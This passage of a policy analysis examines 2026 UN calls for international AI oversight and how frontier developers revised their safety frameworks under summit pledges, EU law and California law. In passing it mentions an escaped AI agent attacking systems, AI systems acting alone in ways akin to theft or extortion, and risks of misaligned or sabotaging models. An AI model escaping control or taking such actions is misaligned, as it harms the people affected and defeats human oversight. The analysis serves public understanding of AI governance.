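The call that Finland and Norway launched at the UN in September 2026 leaves both models open. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that 20 countries issued it, including Canada, Germany, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey. They want UN members to "explore" an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) says the leaders urged binding safety measures, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) says these include mandatory testing and shared incident reporting.

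The mention of verification matters because neither the UN's scientific panel nor its yearly dialogue can verify anything, and the UN advisory body had stopped short of recommending an agency that could. But "explore" commits nobody to creating the institution. Canada, where Cohere is based, is the only country BNN Bloomberg names that is home to a developer that signed the Seoul commitments, so most of these leaders are asking for controls on other countries' companies. They have a legitimate interest, since an escaped agent can attack systems anywhere, but they have little direct power over the companies.

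Some of those companies said they want international rules too. At the Security Council two days after the call, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for cooperation between governments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and fast, accurate incident reports. He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to evaluate and verify frontier capabilities.

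Amodei's narrow agreements may be the most achievable of these ideas. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits such weapons, so governments wouldn't have to accept a new principle. The convention also shows how difficult verification is, because it has been in force since 1975 and still has no inspectors.

### American objections

President Trump rejected international supervision, telling the General Assembly that the United States would oppose any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. His officials argue that international bodies are open to influence from authoritarian governments, and that AI should serve economic growth and liberty. They support some cooperation. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunity that favours growth, at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of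 chips and minerals.

Even supporters of an international supervisor have reason to worry about its security. A body that tested unreleased models would hold information about how to attack computer networks, and perhaps the models themselves, and rival governments would try hard to steal them. It would need very good security, and probably rules that kept some members from seeing some results. Those rules would make the body less attractive to the members denied access.

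But the objection is strongest against a body with its own inspectors. Under the FSB model, American agencies would test American models, and foreign officials would review only whether the United States had suitable rules. The current administration would struggle to pass even that review, because its June 2026 order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

### China's proposals

China supports international institutions for AI, but the one it is building, the World AI Cooperation Organization, is not a supervisor. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Pacific economies later that year. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it. Tanner and colleagues write that its provisional headquarters is in Shanghai and that Chinese officials present it as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation.

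The Chinese government argues mainly for equality between states. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2023 statement of principles, it declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. This argument appeals to governments that worry about losing access to American models and chips. It also suits China, because the United States restricts chip exports to it.

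The Chinese proposals do cover safety. An action plan released in Shanghai in July 2026 includes security governance among its eight areas. The same month, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. Shared tests would help a future supervisor, but China has not offered to let foreigners inspect its developers. The American and Chinese governments disagree about who should lead international cooperation on AI, and neither is proposing to let an outside body supervise its own companies.

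### The EU's renewed push

EU officials hope the American position will soften. According to Uuk's summary of a November 2026 Financial Times report, the EU is again seeking a global agreement on AI after the US midterm elections. Henna Virkkunen is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and argues that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and are likely to happen again. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opportunity but would take time.

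It may take longer than that suggests. Ratifying a treaty requires the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, far more seats than the Democrats won, and the president can veto ordinary laws. The United States will also chair the G7 in 2027, which will give the Trump administration a large say over whether the leaders discuss a supervisor.

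## Whether developers changed their practice, and why

Safety frameworks offer the best test of whether any of these texts changed what developers do, because summit hosts, the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice and American state legislators have all asked for them, and each version has a date. However, the dates can make a text look more influential than it was. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Meta published a revised framework on 14 July 2025, four days after the final Code came out. Meta refused to sign the Code that same week.

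Better evidence that a text changed a company's practice is wording that is very unlikely to have come from another source, or a difference between companies that accepted the text and similar companies that didn't. It also helps to know what else was happening at the time that could explain the change.

| Date | What developers published | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework | The White House was collecting voluntary commitments, and the UK was preparing the Bletchley summit |
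| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Bletchley had ended about six weeks earlier |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | The Seoul summit opened four days later |
| By March 2025 | Nine more frameworks, one of them a draft | The deadline agreed at Seoul was the Paris summit of February 2025 |
| April to September 2025 | New versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind | The EU's Code came out in July, and the legal duties began in August |
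| December 2025 to May 2026 | Separate legal-compliance documents from Anthropic and OpenAI | California's law took effect in January, and the AI Office was due to gain its powers in August |

### Frameworks before Seoul

In 2023, METR introduced the idea of a safety policy built on thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic was the first developer to adopt one, six weeks before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, so its policy can't have resulted from a summit pledge. Anthropic had signed the White House commitments that July, but those did not include such thresholds. The political attention AI was getting that year may still have encouraged the policy.

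It is harder to tell why OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their frameworks. Anthropic (2026) takes some of the credit, writing that both companies adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, though Google DeepMind took eight months. The British government had also encouraged such policies before Bletchley, and Google DeepMind released its framework just before Seoul, when it probably knew roughly what the hosts wanted companies to sign. The Seoul summit may therefore have influenced that framework even though the summit had not yet opened.

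The content of the Seoul commitments came largely from the companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes the commitments as drawing inspiration from three developers' existing frameworks, so those developers influenced the text more than it influenced them.

### The Paris deadline

METR counted three original Seoul signatories that already had detailed policies, and twelve by March 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit or as it opened. The Seoul deadline almost certainly determined the timing, because competition, customers and worried employees may make a company want a framework but don't explain why several published in the same ten days. This is the best evidence that any of the summit pledges influenced developers.

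It is less clear how many developers would have published frameworks anyway. The EU was already drafting a Code that called for them, so the Seoul pledge may only have led Meta and Microsoft to publish some months earlier. Smaller developers such as Naver, Cohere and G42 may well have published frameworks only because of the pledge.

The pledge also had partial effects. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices. Both companies seem to have felt obliged to publish something, but neither produced quite what the signatories had promised.

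All twelve frameworks belong to signatories, but among Chinese developers, signing made no visible difference. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, have none, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one either.

Of the 17 signatories outside China, 12 published a framework, but nearly every leading Western developer signed, so there are hardly any non-signatories to compare them with. Signing was also voluntary, and three signatories had already done most of what they were promising. The scores for the White House commitments have the same weakness.

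### Legal duties and the second document

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before California's law took effect. It was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic presented the framework as its way of meeting one of the law's key requirements.

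OpenAI's equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of 28 May 2026, is more revealing because some of its wording can only have come from California's law. OpenAI states that the document is its framework under that law and its public summary under the EU's Code. It counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which closely follows California's definition. It also borrows the law's description of an AI system acting alone in a way that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it.

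The clearest sign of the EU Code's influence is the section on harmful manipulation in OpenAI's compliance document. OpenAI had moved away from testing for this risk in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism that the company had made mandatory testing for political disinformation voluntary. Thirteen months later, the compliance document included manipulation as one of four categories. The Code, which OpenAI signed, lists manipulation, but California's law does not.

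This is strong evidence that the Code changed the document, but much weaker evidence that it changed what OpenAI does. OpenAI writes that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and that monitoring after release may be better than testing beforehand. It set three capability tiers for each of the other categories but none for manipulation.

One promise in the same document, which resembles the strongest Seoul promise, could matter more. OpenAI writes that if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" unless further safeguards reduce it enough. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the state's attorney general could sue over a breach, although OpenAI still decides how much risk is acceptable.

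Both companies keep their voluntary policies alongside the legal documents. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and Anthropic says in its voluntary policy that it will meet differing legal requirements through separate documents. This arrangement lets a company go beyond the law without creating new legal duties, and weaken its voluntary policy without necessarily changing what a regulator can enforce.

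Legislators mostly wrote down what leading companies were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Anthropic similarly describes the frameworks that the Code requires as building on its own policy. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the law therefore mainly made an existing practice harder to drop.

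The law could have a larger effect on companies that lag behind. xAI, which had missed the Seoul deadline, finished its framework 18 days after the EU duties began. This suggests that legal deadlines may work better than voluntary ones, though one company's timing is weak evidence.

Mistral, which is based in the EU and signed the Code, is evidence for the opposite view because it still had no full public framework in July 2026. But the Code doesn't always require publication, so Mistral may have sent the AI Office an unpublished document. If so, counting public frameworks understates the law's effect.

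### Conduct inside and outside the EU

Developers have sometimes behaved differently in Europe than elsewhere, which may be a sign that EU law changes what they do. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its American and British release, because Ireland's privacy regulator had raised questions. A year later Meta said it would withhold from the EU its next models that handle images as well as text, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

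These cases show that binding rules, backed by a regulator who asks questions, can affect a release. But they are weak evidence about the AI Act, because both came before its duties for general-purpose models and were mainly about personal data. Withholding a product from the EU also doesn't make it safer for people elsewhere, and may only mean that the company finds the EU more troublesome than other markets.

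Training-data summaries should be a clearer test of whether rules change developers' practice, because the AI Act created the duty to publish them. Many companies neglected that duty in its first year. The Act is the obvious explanation for the summaries companies did publish, but not always the only one, because California has also required developers to post information about their training data since January 2026.

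Comparing regions reveals little about whether EU law changed developers' safety documents or testing. A company that writes a safety framework for the EU publishes it online for anyone to read, and it usually trains one model for the whole world. If the Code led a developer to test a model more carefully, users everywhere would benefit, so the comparison would show no difference even though the law had an effect.

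### How developers loosened their frameworks

Publishing a framework is easier than obeying one that requires a long delay. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it added a clause saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

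In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic already had a similar clause and trace how it grew.

| Version of Anthropic's policy | If Anthropic can't make a model safe enough | If a competitor goes ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency" |
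| October 2024 | Do not train or deploy the model | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival is about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Anthropic promises to delay mainly when it has a clear lead, or when all its closest rivals have shown strong safeguards that it doesn't yet match |

Some of the earlier changes also made the policy easier to meet. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted to several lapses, including an evaluation finished three days late and tests that left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the kinds of insider theft those safeguards had to withstand.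 It argued that stolen model weights were not the main danger at that level.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic gave several reasons:

- If it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.
- Capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon, and laboratory trials took so long that newer models were out before they finished.
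- A single company may be unable to reach the highest levels of security. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so passing a threshold would not bring governments in to help.

Anthropic was blunter with the press, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for it for about a year and that some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Williams and Freund describe one possible distortion, in which the company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold because doing so would trigger a pause.

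The first argument has force, but the situation it describes had not happened. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the edition in effect in early December, Anthropic says it is preparing for a case that "has not yet arisen". The timing is also a reason for suspicion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior researcher. Under the old policy, once its models reached that threshold, Anthropic had to publish an explanation of how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. The new policy dropped both the threshold and the obligation, though Anthropic still published a report on sabotage risks for its latest model.

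No official body was responsible for responding to either company, and in February the AI Office could not yet fine developers. Anthropic's rewrite came five days after India's minister announced new company pledges in New Delhi. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an outside group, complained of a "moving goalpost", and the institute told Anthropic to reverse the change.

Others were less hostile. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regretted the loss of firm commitments but thought it more honest to withdraw a promise openly than to break it silently later. Williams and Freund eventually took a similar view. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and worried more that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adopting what Anthropic had added.

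Anthropic mostly added scrutiny. It now publishes a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months and must bring in outside reviewers in some cases. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and extensive internal data, unpublished evidence that outsiders rarely get to use to challenge a developer's conclusions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

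Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as explaining that it based this on "what we expect from future models" and not on current ones. Crossing a similar threshold in the previous version of the policy would probably have required stronger security or a pause, unless Anthropic used its clause about competitors. Under the current version, the consequences are mostly further reports, outside review and work on planned safeguards.

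### Competing explanations

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, gives the fullest account of how safety practices spread without governments. Amodei writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

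This is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and can choose where they work. It also fits how quickly OpenAI followed Anthropic in 2023. But Amodei is describing his own company's good influence, and he gives no figures or examples that an outsider could check. His account is also less convincing because Anthropic and OpenAI both cite competitors as a reason for looser commitments. Most likely, companies copy a rival's safety practice when it is easy to adopt, and hesitate when it might weaken their competitive position.

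Employees can also push their company to change. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Staff who believe this have a strong motive to press for safeguards, whatever governments have declared. A resignation is good evidence of the belief, but it doesn't show that the company changed any practice as a result.

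Anthropic's own policy may have changed its conduct more than any summit did. The company says it developed better filters for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons because a rule in its policy, which predates the Seoul summit, required stronger safeguards at a certain threshold. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but its account links a specific rule to a specific piece of engineering, and the company admits in the same post that other parts of the policy failed.

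Fear of lawsuits probably explains a different set of changes. The Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of wrongful-death claims over chatbots and suicide against companies including OpenAI and Google. These claims give developers good reason to change how chatbots talk to people in distress, but much less reason to write thresholds for biological weapons. Investor law applies more directly to frontier risks. A company that misleads investors in a share prospectus can face expensive claims, so Anthropic had a financial reason to describe its threshold accurately, which no summit pledge had given it.

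The rival explanation with the most support is that developers changed their practice because they expected new laws. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and EU deadlines approached. Meta's inclusion supports this explanation, because the company had rejected the Code but remained subject to the AI Act and to California's law. The deadlines made the frameworks longer more than they made them firmer, since the institute still found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits.

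Companies also try to shape the laws they expect. Anthropic supported California's bill and argued that it would stop developers from abandoning transparency commitments "quietly later", according to *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025). In June 2026 OpenAI proposed turning the California and New York laws, along with a similar Illinois bill, into a federal framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The same month Anthropic asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, according to *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026). This is at least consistent with its reasons for dropping the pause, because if no company can be expected to stop alone, someone needs the power to stop them all.

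Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could help them agree on costly safeguards that none would adopt alone, but it could also help them argue that they don't need a regulator.

The US government has influenced frontier developers without any international text. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that let the government test their models (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading developers met officials at the White House in August, and that a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models followed. Both arrangements are voluntary, but companies agreed to the framework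 soon after learning that the government might otherwise restrict their models by order. In June, an export order had shut down Fable 5 within days of its release, and OpenAI later faced similar restrictions on its Sol model. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 fit to release under its own policy, and took it down because a government with power over the company told it to.
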